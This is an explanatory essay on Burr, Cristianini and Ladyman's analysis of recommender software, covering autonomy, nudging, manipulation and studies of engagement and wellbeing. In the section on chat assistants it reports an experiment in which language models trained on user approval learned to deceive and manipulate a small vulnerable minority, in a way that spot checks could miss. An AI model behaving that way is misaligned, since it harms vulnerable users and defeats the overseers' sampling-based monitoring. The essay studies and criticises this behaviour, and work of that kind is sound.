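# James Ladyman and co-authors on autonomy, manipulation and wellbeing under recommender agents

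## The 2018 paper and its model of software that is rewarded for what users do

A recommender system is software that chooses which items from a catalogue a person sees. Video sites, news feeds, social networks and online shops all use one because their catalogues are too large for anyone to look through. The software learns from what people do on the site. Many of the companies that run it make their money from advertising, so they gain when people click more often and stay longer. It is unclear how often their users also benefit.

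In *An Analysis of the Interaction Between Intelligent Software Agents and Human Users*, Burr, Cristianini and Ladyman (2018) argued that software rewarded for what users do can learn people's weaknesses instead of their wishes, steer them away from what benefits them, and undermine their autonomy. The article was published in *Minds and Machines* and had 170 citations in Scopus by mid-2026. Christopher Burr and Nello Cristianini worked in computer science at the University of Bristol, where Cristianini led the research project behind the article, according to AIhub's *AI and human autonomy* (2020). James Ladyman is a philosopher of science at the same university. Its profile *Professor James Ladyman* says he is best known for his work on complex systems and on structural realism, roughly the view that science gets the structure of the world right even where it is wrong about the things in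 it. The three authors do not say who wrote which part. Cristianini and Ladyman later extended the analysis from single programs to whole online platforms in *The social turn of artificial intelligence* (2021), written with Scantamburlo.

### What the software does

Recommender systems commonly work in one of two ways. In collaborative filtering, the software finds users with similar records and offers each of them what the others liked. It needs only users' preferences, not information about the items. In content-based filtering, the software describes the items, for instance by their words or genre, and offers users items similar to those they chose before.

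Both methods need a record of how people reacted. A site could ask for ratings, but watching what people click is easier and does not interrupt them, so the software treats a click as a sign that the item was relevant. The usual measure is the click-through rate (CTR), the share of displayed items that users click. Burr and colleagues use CTR as their running example but add that any other measure of success would serve, such as shares or likes. They also point out that technical writers often treat "maximise relevance for the user" and "maximise CTR" as interchangeable descriptions of the software's goal, though the two can differ.

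Ladyman and his co-authors call a program of this sort an intelligent software agent, or ISA, adapting the definition from a standard AI textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig. An ISA has a model of its environment, uses the model to take actions that help it reach its goals, and updates the model with information it gathers. In the cases they study, the environment includes a human user, and the software reaches its goal only if the user does certain things, such as clicking, buying or exercising. Recommender systems, fitness trackers and some video games fit the definition.

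The interaction runs in a cycle:

1. The ISA picks an action from those open to it. A video site shows six thumbnails, in a certain order, with certain pictures and titles.
2. The user acts, by clicking one of them or by leaving. The choice reveals something about what the user knows and prefers, and it also settles how much reward the ISA gets.
3. The ISA updates its model, and the cycle starts again.

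The user's click is therefore both the evidence from which the software learns about the user and the outcome it is rewarded for bringing about. A doctor who learned about patients only from which pills they bought, and earned a commission on those pills, would be in a similar position.

Here, a "goal" is just a quantity that the developer has set the program to maximise, and "beliefs" are just a set of estimated probabilities. Burr and colleagues take no side on whether an ISA counts as a moral agent, but its effects on people matter morally either way.

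### Expected utility and its shortcuts

The authors describe the software and the user with the same piece of decision theory. An agent in situation *s* can take any of several actions *a*. Each action may lead to various outcomes *s′*. The agent has an estimate of how likely each outcome is, written P(s′ | a, s), and a number for how much it values that outcome, written U(a, s′), its utility. The expected utility of an action is the average value of its outcomes, weighted by how likely they are:

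EU(a, s) = Σ P(s′ | a, s) × U(a, s′), summed over all outcomes s′.

An ideally rational agent works this out for every available action and takes the one with the highest total.

In an invented example, a video site's software gets a utility of 1 for a click and 0 for no click. It can show a documentary, which people like the viewer click 6% of the time, or a celebrity clip, which they click 9% of the time. The documentary's expected utility is 0.06 × 1 + 0.94 × 0 = 0.06 and the clip's is 0.09, so the software shows the clip. With this reward, maximising expected utility is the same as maximising CTR, and the calculation doesn't include what the viewer thought of the clip afterwards.

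The reward can be more elaborate. Burr and colleagues describe Google's advertising system, which combines the price advertisers offer for a click with the estimated chance that a particular user will click. Again with invented figures, a 40p bid with a 2% chance of a click is worth 0.8p per showing, so it beats a 10p bid with a 5% chance, which is worth 0.5p. The system makes this comparison in the milliseconds before a page loads.

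The user also has a utility function, perhaps to do with being informed or entertained. The software and the user in effect cooperate where their functions agree, and compete, as in chess, to the degree that the functions differ. The model therefore allows for both good and bad recommender systems, depending on how far the two functions overlap.

No real agent does the full calculation, because it would have to know every available action, foresee every outcome, and have the time and memory to add it all up. The 2018 paper builds on the economist Herbert Simon's work on "bounded rationality", which starts from these limits. People rely on heuristics, rules of thumb that give decent answers in familiar settings but can go badly wrong elsewhere. For example, someone might pick the first result on a list, or the one their friends picked.

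Many learning programs also take a shortcut. They keep a running estimate of how much reward an action tends to bring and adjust it with experience, without ever listing the action's possible outcomes. "Bandit" algorithms, which web designers use to compare versions of a page, mostly repeat what has worked but occasionally try something else. Designers also run A/B tests, which show different versions to different users, as Google did with 41 shades of blue for its links.

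This affects the question of blame, because a program of this kind can find a picture or layout that works extremely well without representing why it works. If it works because it plays on a common human bias, it may be that no engineer intended this or knows about it. Anyone who knows a person's mental shortcuts, or has software that has in effect found them, can lead that person away from the choice they would have made with more thought.

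### Four kinds of influence

In this model, an outsider can influence several parts of a person's decision: the options, the expectations about what each option will bring, the real payoffs, and the shortcuts used instead of a full calculation. Burr and colleagues classify the ways an ISA can influence a user by which of these parts it affects.

In **coercion**, the ISA removes some of the user's possible actions or attaches conditions to them. One example is a promotional video that users cannot skip on the way to the information they came for. Another is a service that demands personal data before it lets anyone in. The paper calls the unskippable video a mild case, though "coercion" still seems a strong word for it, since the user can close the page. The paper acknowledges that the boundary is hard to draw. A German competition case against Facebook raised the question of whether the company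 was using its popularity, and people's fear of being cut off socially, to force its data terms on them, or whether these were ordinary terms that anyone could refuse.

In **deception**, the ISA gives the user false expectations by misrepresenting an option, and the user then chooses sensibly based on them. The standard case is clickbait, where a headline promises an answer that the reader doesn't find after clicking. In terms of the formula, the reader gave too high a probability to the outcome "I learn something". The click raises CTR even though the reader gains nothing. Phishing scams and pop-ups that warn of a non-existent virus are also forms of deception.

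In **trading**, the ISA uses some information about what the user wants to offer options that it expects to bring real benefits to both sides. For example, a news site gets a click by recommending an article worth reading, and a shop makes a sale by offering a discount. A hotel booking site may ask whether the visitor cares more about price or location, or infer it from past behaviour, or its designers may assume that everyone wants the cheapest room. Ladyman and his co-authors add that the ISA models the user's utility but does not adopt it as its own, so it benefits the user only as a means to getting the click. It is helpful only as long as this serves its own goal, and they see tension arise as soon as, say, a video site must choose between recommending a free film and one that brings in money.

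**Nudging** works through mental shortcuts. The term comes from Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein's 2008 book *Nudge*, where it means changing how a choice is presented so that people predictably choose differently, without forbidding any option or much changing the economic incentives. An ISA nudges when it uses emotional associations or social effects to get a user to click on an item that suits the ISA better than it suits the user. This doesn't deceive the user, because the item is what it appears to be. A nudge can also be harmless, as when a fitness tracker reminds its wearer to get ready for bed at the hour they earlier said they wanted to sleep.

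Ladyman and his co-authors group trading and nudging together as "persuasion", by which they mean any influence that involves neither coercion nor deception. This is broader than the ordinary meaning, since a nudge need not give the user any reason to act. They treat trading and nudging as two important kinds of persuasion but do not claim that they are the only ones. For example, a label that truthfully warns "this article is from 2011" changes what the reader expects without deceiving anyone, yet it does not fit easily into either category. The categories can also overlap in practice, since an emotional headline that exaggerates a little may both nudge and deceive. Later disputes over manipulation mostly concern the line between nudging and deception, though the paper does not use the word "manipulation" for any of its categories.

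### Feedback, and changes in the user

Users learn as well as the software, so each adapts to the other. Burr and colleagues describe this with two terms from control theory. In a positive feedback loop, a change in one part of a system increases another part, which in turn increases the first. "Positive" does not mean good here, since the howl of a microphone held too near its loudspeaker is also positive feedback. As an online example, Burr and colleagues describe a viewer who finishes a recommended video wanting another, finds the next one already loading, and ends up watching far more than they meant to. In a negative feedback loop, a change sets off something that cancels it. For example, a person with a question gets the answer from a search engine and leaves because the need is gone.

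According to a footnote, a user leaving a search engine promptly may be a sign of success, whereas social networks do not seem to aim for short visits. Leaving can therefore count as a good or bad result, depending on the reward the company has chosen.

When such loops run for long enough, they may change the user in lasting ways that nobody intended, which the authors call second-order effects. The summary box in *An Analysis of the Interaction Between Intelligent Software Agents and Human Users* uses the two terms of the formula to sort these effects into changes in beliefs (P) and changes in what the person values (U). For example, a reader who sees only one side of an argument may come to think that everyone agrees with it, click on more of the same, and then be shown still more. For changes in values, the authors have behavioural addiction in mind. They presented both kinds of change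 as possibilities, and said in 2018 that there was too little evidence to settle the question of addiction.

### Autonomy, utility and wellbeing

Whether ISAs can undermine autonomy depends on what autonomy is. Philosophers broadly agree that it is the ability to govern one's own behaviour, and Burr and colleagues draw on two families of theories about what this ability requires.

Procedural theories define autonomy by the internal process that leads a person to act. The paper's example is Harry Frankfurt's theory, in which autonomy requires acting in line with one's higher-order desires, or desires about which desires to act on. Suppose someone wants to watch one more episode at one in the morning but also wants not to act on that desire. If the next episode starts by itself and they keep watching, they are acting on a desire they do not endorse.

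In substantive-relational theories, for which the authors cite Catriona Mackenzie, autonomy depends on whether a person's material and social surroundings give them genuine opportunities to act. "Relational" signals that an autonomous person can depend on others, which is normal and often valuable. On this view, whether members of a social network could leave without losing touch with everyone they know matters more than whether they endorse their own scrolling.

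Coercion is the clearer problem for a theory like Mackenzie's, because it takes away opportunities. The authors apply Frankfurt's theory to nudges, which tend to work on quick, automatic processes, often below awareness, and so bypass the reflection in which a person could ask whether they endorse what they are doing. An ISA may also learn which nudges work on one particular person, which a government leaflet cannot do. The authors see a tension with autonomy here "on the face of it", but they allow that some nudges prompt people to stop and think.

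Autonomy and utility can also diverge. Burr and colleagues consider a user who ignores good recommendations and browses the full catalogue. That person is deciding for themselves but may well end up with a worse film. A well-chosen default setting can leave people better off by making a decision for them.

Ladyman and his co-authors offer no theory of wellbeing, meaning how well a person's life goes for them. They work mostly with utility, and they explain in a footnote that they use the term as decision theorists do, without commitment to any ethical theory. In that usage, a utility function records what an agent prefers, which may not be what is good for the agent. They also ask, without answering, whether ISAs could pursue users' long-term happiness over their short-term desires, and whether it would be acceptable to give a user who shows signs of addiction a "healthier utility function".

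This restraint lets people with very different moral views use the model, but it limits how well the model can assess second-order effects. Suppose that months with a video feed have changed someone's utility function, so that they now rank another hour of clips above an hour of sleep. By the new function, the extra hour of clips is a gain, and supplying it counts as trading by the ISA. To say that this person is worse off, one has to appeal to something outside the formula: their earlier preferences, their higher-order desires, the regret that many people report about their time on social media, or a view about what is good for human beings.

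## Whether engagement shows what users want or what they cannot resist

Since Paul Samuelson's work in 1938, many economists have assumed that people's choices reveal their preferences. On this view, a record of people's choices is enough to work out their utility function, without asking them what they want or judging what is good for them. Burr and colleagues see the same assumption behind the mass collection of clicks. If that assumption is right, software that learns from clicks is learning what its users want.

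### The case for trusting clicks

Clicks have advantages over stated opinions as evidence of what users want. People can say in a survey that they would like more documentaries without giving anything up, whereas watching a video takes time they could have spent on something else. Users can also switch to a rival site within seconds, so a site that keeps wasting their time should lose them.

Recommendations also save effort. Ladyman and his co-authors accept that software that removes the worst options can help people with limited time act in line with their own goals.

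Social media may benefit its users greatly. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) cites estimates that individual platforms give Americans between $50 billion and more than $300 billion a year in consumer surplus, the value people get from a product beyond what they pay for it. Someone who defends clicks as evidence of what users want can also argue that people who call their scrolling a waste of time, but return to it every evening, actually prefer to scroll, and that when they complain they are describing the person they would like to be.

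### What a click leaves out

The 2018 paper starts from the premise that a click shows that an item looked rewarding enough to click, but not why. The person may have needed the information, had nothing better to do, or found the picture hard to ignore. The software cannot observe anyone's beliefs or utility, so it has to infer them from behaviour, and a need and a weakness can produce the same behaviour. The software also gets the same reward in either case, so it will show more of whatever gets clicks. If a weakness is producing the clicks, each round of learning makes the software better at triggering that weakness.

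In an invented example of how this can go wrong, a site can recommend either of two videos, and a user who doesn't click gets a value of 0.

| | Chance of a click | Value to the user after a click | Expected value to the user per showing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video A | 0.30 | −1 | 0.30 × (−1) = −0.3 |
| Video B | 0.20 | +3 | 0.20 × 3 = +0.6 |

After showing each video 1,000 times, the software has about 300 clicks for A and 200 for B, so it picks A. The next 1,000 showings of A leave users worse off by 300 units in total, whereas B would have left them better off by 600. The data the software learns from does not include the effect of each click on the user, which is −1 for A and +3 for B.

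With other numbers, clicks are a good guide. If a click on A were worth more than +2 to the user, A would be the better recommendation, because 0.30 × 2 = 0.6. Ranking by clicks can pick the right video even when it is a little less satisfying than its rival. The argument shows that clicks can mislead, but finding out how often they do requires experiments.

Defenders of clicks can reply that users are free to leave, so those who feel worse after watching A should learn to skip it, and its click rate will then fall below B's. They probably do learn this with misleading headlines, which disappoint readers within seconds. They are less likely to learn it if the harm is tiredness the next morning, or if the thumbnail is as tempting the tenth time as the first. Much of the dispute depends on how well people correct their own bad choices.

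It is also unclear which preferences the software should learn. Psychologists often distinguish fast, habitual decisions from slow, deliberate ones, and Burr and colleagues doubt that software could tell from behaviour alone which kind produced a click. In a footnote, they cite research suggesting that people often have no settled preference beforehand and construct one when they have to choose. In those cases, a click can neither reveal an earlier preference nor go against one. Anyone who says that the software gives people what they cannot resist instead of what they want then needs another standard for what people want, such as what they say when they stop to think.

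### Regretted apps and tabloid headlines

Burr and colleagues offered two pieces of evidence that what people click on can differ from what they want. The first was data from Time Well Spent, a campaign about technology and attention, and Moment, an app that tracks phone use. People appeared to most regret using the apps they used most. Facebook users spent an average of 59 minutes a day on it, and 64% of them regretted their use.

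These figures rely on people's own reports of regret, and people who install an app to track their phone use probably worry about it more than most. Regret about an hour on Facebook also doesn't show which part of the hour was the problem. Someone might value the first ten minutes, spent on news from friends, and regret the rest.

The second came from *What Makes Us Click* (Hensinger, Flaounas and Cristianini, 2012), which shares an author with the 2018 paper. The researchers collected a year of articles from six news outlets, including the BBC. They paired top stories that had made the "most popular" list with top stories from the same day that had not. For each outlet, they trained a model to distinguish the two using the words in the title and short description, and to score articles for their appeal to that outlet's readers. They used the BBC model to score the top stories of 33 outlets.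 The Daily Mirror, the Daily Mail and the Sun scored highest, and the BBC was ninth from the bottom.

Burr and colleagues asked why, if this model is right, BBC readers don't just read the tabloids. They suggested that these readers may not go looking for tabloid-style stories but cannot resist them when they see them. Other explanations fit the ranking equally well. The Daily Telegraph and the Guardian also scored well above the BBC, so the model was not simply detecting tabloids. The model also treated all BBC readers as one group and had no information about pictures. Hensinger and colleagues warned that they had measured what makes people click an article, not what makes them choose an outlet. A reader may choose the BBC because they trust it and then click on its lightest story without losing self-control or regretting it.

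### What people say about the posts that software picks

A better test asks the same people about the same items. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, did this with 806 Twitter users in February 2023. They used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown each person, and also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then saw all the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see more like them.

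Twitter's own tests had found that people spent more time on the site with the ranked feed, so by the standard of revealed preference they preferred it. But when asked, people rated the ranked tweets only 0.06 standard deviations (SD) higher, and by a common rule of thumb even 0.2 SD is small. They rated the ranked political tweets 0.18 SD lower. The ranked tweets also expressed more anger (0.47 SD) and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents (0.24 SD). Readers reported feeling angrier after reading them, but also slightly happier.

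This is fairly good evidence that the political content users click on differs from what they want to see, and it suggests that the gap is small or absent for much other content. But Milli and colleagues took a single snapshot of each feed, and their participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. A defender of clicks could also argue that they reflect users' wishes more honestly than survey answers do.

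In *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) compared the feed with people's broader values. They recruited 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) in autumn 2024. Participants reported how much they cared about 19 values, such as tradition, caring and protecting nature, and a language model labelled the values expressed in posts. The researchers then correlated the order of the values in participants' reports with their order in the posts, on a scale from −1 (opposite) to +1 (identical).

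Posts from the accounts people chose to follow matched their values moderately well, with an average correlation of 0.30. The values that X's ranking favoured when it selected from those posts correlated negatively with people's own (−0.15). The mismatch was greater for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), whose correlation was slightly positive in a replication.

Epstein and colleagues think that replies may explain part of this mismatch. People mostly liked and reposted things that fitted their values, but the posts they replied to fitted much less well, and for Democrats went slightly against their values. People often reply to argue. Code that Twitter published in 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like, so a user who keeps objecting to a kind of post may get more of it. This would be a clear case of software that records a reaction without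 the reason for it. But the researchers had engagement data with labelled values from only 149 people, and they did not test whether replying causes the mismatch.

### Compulsive use and wellbeing

The discussion so far has treated the user's preferences as fixed. The 2018 paper describes second-order effects, which are lasting changes in the user that nobody intended. These would make clicks a worse guide to what the user wants over time, because the software would be learning from preferences it had helped to shape.

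The suggested mechanism for changes in utility is variable reward. Someone who pulls down the screen to refresh a feed, like a gambler playing a slot machine, may get something delightful or nothing. Unpredictable rewards are good at keeping people coming back, and software that chooses the rewards can learn which ones work. Burr and colleagues quote Facebook's former president Sean Parker as saying that the designers were "exploiting a vulnerability in human psychology", but they do not treat this as proof. In footnotes, they cite reviews that found too little support for calling heavy social media use a behavioural addiction, and note that one study with positive results used altered criteria and a sample of college students.

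Allcott and colleagues have since measured two parts of addiction as economists define it. One is habit formation, where using something now makes a person use it more later. The other is a self-control problem, where people plan to cut down and then don't. In 2020 they recruited about 2,000 American adults and tracked their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

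To test for habit, the researchers paid some participants $2.50 for every hour by which they reduced their use over three weeks. Their use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. Six weeks after the payments ended, they still used the apps 12 minutes a day less than the control group. To test for self-control problems, the researchers let some participants set daily limits on their own apps. The feature was optional, but 89% used it, and use across the whole group fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%. On average, participants were willing to pay $4.20 to keep the feature for three more weeks.

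The second result is hard to reconcile with the simple version of revealed preference. Opening the app and paying to have it blocked are both choices, but they imply opposite preferences. Allcott and colleagues estimated, using experiments and an economic model, that people would use social media 31% less (48 minutes a day) if they had no self-control problems.

In the model, about two-thirds of use does not come from self-control problems. These problems accounted for less than 10 minutes of use a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. The researchers estimated the loss from overuse at around $20 billion a year across the United States, which is below even the low estimate of the consumer surplus from a single platform. Their participants were volunteers who had help choosing their limits, so a limit feature alone would probably do less. The study also took place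 before short videos spread across most platforms. Most importantly for the 2018 argument, it measured the pull of whole apps, including messages from friends, and did not isolate the effect of the software that ranks the feed.

If compulsive use does serious harm, people should feel better when they cut down. In this experiment they felt only slightly better. The payments raised an overall measure of wellbeing by 0.09 standard deviations. The limits raised it by 0.04, which could have been chance. The gains came mostly from better concentration, and neither treatment had a significant effect on happiness, life satisfaction, depression or anxiety.

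A larger pair of experiments also found small effects. For *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State* (2025), Allcott, Gentzkow, Wittenbrink and co-authors paid 35,000 people (PetaPixel, 2025) to deactivate one of the two networks before the 2020 US election. One group stayed off for six weeks and the control group for only the first of those weeks. Staying off Facebook improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.060 SD, and staying off Instagram improved it by 0.041 SD. The researchers likened this to about 3.8% more people saying they felt happy "often" instead of "sometimes" (Business Today, 2026). The Instagram result was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of outcomes they had tested (Reason, 2025).

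These results give little support to the idea that engagement-driven software makes the typical adult user much less happy. They are weaker evidence about children, who were not in the *Digital addiction* sample. Even among adults, a minority can be seriously harmed without this showing in the average, and six weeks may be too short to undo years of habit.

### Beliefs and polarisation

The concern about changes in belief is the "filter bubble", a loop in which one-sided political reading leads to more one-sided recommendations. Burr and colleagues explain that this could mislead people because they tend to treat a feed as a fair sample of what is going on, when it contains what the software predicts they will click.

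The 2018 paper reports mixed evidence on whether social media and search divide people politically. Researchers working with Facebook found that its ranking slightly reduced how much people saw from the other political side, but that their choice of friends mattered more. A study of 50,000 Americans' browsing found that articles reached through social media and search were more politically segregated, yet these routes also exposed people to more opposing views. Polarisation in the United States grew fastest among people over 75, who use social media least.

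Researchers also did not find the effect in later experiments on Facebook and Instagram. During the 2020 election, they worked with Meta, the platforms' owner, to replace the ranked feed with a chronological one for some users. These users saw quite different political content and used the platforms less, but the researchers detected no change in their political attitudes or polarisation.

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, suspected that switching a ranked feed off might be the wrong way to test its effects, because those effects could persist afterwards. In the summer of 2023 they randomly assigned American users of X to the ranked or the chronological feed for seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the study. About a quarter had already been using the chronological feed, so the researchers could also test the effect of switching the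 ranking on.

Switching the ranked feed on increased engagement by 0.14 SD and moved answers on policy and current events in a conservative direction by 0.12 SD. For example, 25% of those who switched called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Switching the ranking off had no comparable effect. Gauthier and colleagues found a likely reason, which is that the ranked feed led some users to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after the ranking was switched off.

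This experiment is the best evidence so far for a second-order effect on beliefs, and it weakens the earlier null results, which came from switching a feed off. The researchers found an average shift in one direction, and no significant change in party loyalty, hostility between the parties, or wellbeing. That doesn't fit the filter bubble very well, because a bubble should push people on each side further apart. The experiment also doesn't show that the reward for engagement caused the shift, since a company can build other aims into its ranking.

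### Chat assistants trained on approval

The argument about clicks should apply to any software whose reward depends on a user's reaction. Chat assistants are a useful test because developers can train them on users' thumbs-up ratings, which look like a better sign of what people want than clicks.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained language models with reinforcement learning, rewarding them for approval from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive users when this brought better ratings. Even when only 2% of the simulated users were vulnerable to this, the models learned to identify and target them while treating everyone else properly.

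In this experiment the software did what Burr and colleagues had feared, with explicit approval as the signal instead of clicks. Someone checking a random sample of conversations could easily have missed this, since 98% of the users got normal answers. But Williams and Carroll created the vulnerable users themselves, so their result shows that software trained this way can find a weakness when there is one, not how many real people have such weaknesses.

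## When a nudge becomes manipulation

Williams and Carroll described their chat models as learning to manipulate people. The 2018 paper by Burr and colleagues has no category called manipulation and defines no threshold at which a nudge becomes wrong. In a footnote, they repeat Cass Sunstein's warning that abstractions such as "autonomy" and "manipulation" cause serious confusion unless people tie them to concrete practices. Burr later used the word himself in "Digital Manipulation and Mental Integrity", a chapter he wrote with the philosopher Geoff Keeling for *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation* (2022). But the 2018 argument implies a line between acceptable and unacceptable nudges, and other philosophers have drawn that line in a different place.

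### The line that the 2018 argument implies

A nudge is in tension with Frankfurt's theory when it produces a choice before the person has asked whether they endorse it. Software can also adapt its nudges. Some app developers monitor players' attention and adjust a game just before they lose interest and quit, probably to keep them near the parts that cost money. Ladyman and his co-authors warn that such software may end up promoting the most compelling offers instead of the most relevant ones.

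Ladyman and his co-authors are most concerned about nudges that work against the user's interest, which they think can reduce both autonomy and utility. They seem to imply that a nudge is unacceptable when it both bypasses the user's reflection and steers them towards something worse for them. Both conditions are needed, because a sensible default setting bypasses reflection but may do people good, and an honest but mistaken film review can lead to a bad evening without bypassing reflection.

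Ladyman and his co-authors concede that some framing is unavoidable, which makes the line between a nudge and manipulation harder to apply. A list of videos has to be in some order, and even an alphabetical list nudges people towards titles beginning with A. Any objection therefore has to be to how the software arrived at the order or where the order leads people, rather than to the presence of a nudge.

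Some nudges prompt reflection by giving people an extra chance to check what they are doing. A social network could ask people whether they trust an upsetting news story before they share it, and an email program could suggest a pause before an angry message goes out. Defaults, by contrast, cut people out of the decision, so they rest on the assumption that people want the default outcome.

### Autonomy and utility in four combinations

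Burr and colleagues suggest asking whether a nudge promotes or restricts the user's autonomy, and whether it raises or lowers their utility. The table applies these questions to a film site. The top-right example adapts one of theirs, and the others are invented.

| | Utility goes up | Utility goes down |
|---|---|---|
| **Autonomy promoted** | The site asks what the viewer is in the mood for and explains each suggestion. The viewer makes an informed choice and enjoys the film. | The site encourages the viewer to browse the full catalogue. They pass over good suggestions and choose a dull film. |
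| **Autonomy restricted** | The site starts a well-chosen film by default. The viewer never really decides, but has a good evening. | The site has learned that this viewer can't resist crime thumbnails late at night. They click, and regret it the next day. |

The bottom-left cell is the most disputed, because the site has made the decision for the viewer's own good. In *AI Systems and Respect for Human Autonomy* (2021), Laitinen and Sahlgren, two philosophers at Tampere University, accept such paternalism only if the person would otherwise face a substantial harm or loss, the interference is highly likely to prevent it, the benefits outweigh the risks, and no less restrictive method would work. Choosing someone's film for them would rarely meet these conditions, because a dull evening is a minor harm.

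The paper's example for the bottom-right cell, "a coercive or deceptive nudge", contradicts its definition of nudging as influence without coercion or deception. The authors may just have been using the word loosely, but the slip leaves the worst cell without a proper example of a nudge, and the paper's main concern belongs in that cell. The site with the crime thumbnails has only identified what this person can't resist at midnight. It removes no options and misrepresents nothing, since the film really is a crime film.

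### Levy and Keeling on nudges to reason

The authors draw on the philosopher Neil Levy for the idea that a nudge can support reflection. In *Nudges in a post-truth world*, Levy (2017) defined a "nudge to reason" as one that changes people's minds by making them more responsive to genuine evidence. His main example is the choice of messenger. In research he cites, corrections of myths about President Obama's policies backfired with conservatives when they came from a liberal news channel and think tank, but worked when the channel and think tank were conservative. Someone who wants people to accept a true correction could therefore look for a messenger those people trust.

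Levy argues that giving evidence more weight because of who presents it need not be a bias. People cannot check most of what others tell them, so it makes sense to trust sources more when they have been right before, mean them no harm, or are admitting something against their own interests. He counts a mental process as part of reasoning if it regularly and reliably supports better deliberation, even when it is quick and unconscious. On his account, a nudge that works through such a process appeals to the person's judgement rather than exploiting a bias.

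Keeling (2017), in *Autonomy, Nudging and Post-Truth Politics*, replied that a nudge can leave people's reasoning intact and still deceive them. Suppose someone has to choose between A and B, and there are two relevant pieces of evidence. Either piece alone favours A, but together they favour B. An adviser who mentions only one piece can mislead the person into choosing A, even though the person reasons correctly from what they know.

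Keeling's other example is a law that requires newspapers to print arguments from the opposing political side so that readers become more open to them. He thinks this is disrespectful because it treats readers as unable to judge for themselves which sources to trust.

In *Nudges to reason* (2017), Levy answered that every way of changing minds can be deceptive, including ordinary argument, so the risk of deception is no special reason to distrust nudges. The newspaper law is deceptive only if the government keeps it secret, and readers can skip the articles. If putting unwanted information in front of people is disrespectful, arguing with them is equally disrespectful.

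Levy's argument is the stronger one on nudges to reason. But he defends only nudges that make people more responsive to evidence, and rewarding software for clicks does not limit it to those. Keeling's example of the missing evidence also applies to filter bubbles, where even a careful reader can reach the wrong conclusion. The 2018 argument implies a line between nudges and manipulation that would miss this case, because the reader has reflected properly on a skewed selection of evidence.

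### Whether ordinary recommendations threaten autonomy

Laitinen and Sahlgren think that most recommender systems are not coercive. When Spotify suggests a song, the listener can play something else, and this is still true when the suggestions are personalised and keep changing. They see the danger in features that a system may or may not have, such as secrecy about how it works, loss of privacy, and the amount of nudging. In their view, anyone who deliberately nudges people should be able to say so openly when asked, in terms those people could accept. They also warn against describing users as helpless, since respecting people's autonomy includes recognising that they can judge a technology for themselves and stop using it.

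Varshney (2020), in *Respect for Human Autonomy in Recommender Systems*, takes a much harsher view. He notes that almost all theories of autonomy require both independence from controlling influences and the capacity for intentional action. He argues that recommender systems deprive users of the first by controlling what they see, and often of the second, because people rarely give informed consent to a take-it-or-leave-it service.

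Varshney is surely right that these systems influence people. He cites an experiment in which predictive text made people's writing shorter and more predictable. But influence is much weaker than control, and a friend's film recommendations also change what people watch without controlling them. His point about consent is stronger, at least for services that people would find hard to leave.

### Three tests for manipulation

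The best-known definition of online manipulation comes from Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019). In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, they define manipulating someone as intentionally and covertly influencing that person's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how the person decides. An influence is covert if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it by trying to work out what was affecting them. Persuasion and coercion are open, because people usually know when someone is arguing with them or threatening them. On this account, deception is one kind of manipulation, and secretly exploiting someone's emotions or biases is another.

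Only some nudges therefore count as manipulation. A nutrition label doesn't, because it is in plain view and helps people think. Placing healthy food at eye level in a cafeteria is "plausibly manipulative", because it is meant to work outside people's awareness and uses a bias. Susser and colleagues add that manipulation can still be justified if it does enough good. They think information technology is especially suited to manipulation, because data about people's behaviour reveals their individual weaknesses and a website can change its design to use those weaknesses. Hofmann (2026) raises a similar concern in *Artificial autonomy and algorithmic paternalism*, giving the example of showing advertisements for luxury goods to people anxious about their social status.

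Klenk, a philosopher at Delft University of Technology, rejects the requirement that manipulation be hidden. *(Online) manipulation* (Klenk 2021) gives the guilt trip as a counterexample. When a parent sighs that they will just spend their birthday alone, their child may see exactly what the parent is doing and still give in. Susser and colleagues suspect that such cases are failed attempts at hidden influence. In their view, once people know about an influence, they can take it into account like any other.

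*The effect of nudges on autonomy in hypothetical and real life settings* (2021) cites studies in which nudges worked just as well when people were told what the nudges were for and how they worked. If knowing about a nudge doesn't weaken it, a test for manipulation based on secrecy will miss many of the nudges that people have trouble resisting.

If manipulation can be open, something other than secrecy must distinguish it from coercion and persuasion. Klenk proposes carelessness, meaning that a manipulator is indifferent to whether the person has good reasons for what they end up doing. The parent in the example wants a visit and doesn't care whether the child has a good reason to make it.

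This test suits software well, because an ISA that learns from clicks doesn't have to hide anything and its reward doesn't depend on the user's reasons. But the test may cover too much. In what the 2018 paper calls trading, the ISA helps the user only as a means to its own reward, so on a strict reading even an excellent recommendation would be careless. Almost every commercial recommender would then count as manipulative, unless one looked at whether its designers took care over users' reasons.

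In *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, Ashton and Franklin (2022) look at what happens to the user's preferences. They use "meta-preferences" for preferences about one's own preferences, much like Frankfurt's higher-order desires. A guilty pleasure, for example, is something a person likes but wishes they didn't. People also have preferences about how their tastes develop. One of the two authors dislikes mushrooms but wishes they liked them, and would presumably welcome a cookery site that changed this.

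Ashton and Franklin define manipulation as an outsider deliberately changing someone's preferences without that person's permission, whether or not the change is hidden. Software that shifts people's tastes may therefore be serving them or manipulating them, and only their meta-preferences can show which. Judging by its title, *Nudging against consent is effective but lowers welfare* (2024) gives some support to the importance of permission, because nudges people had not agreed to still worked but left them worse off. Ashton and Franklin acknowledge a gap in their account, since software could change people's meta-preferences first and then satisfy them.

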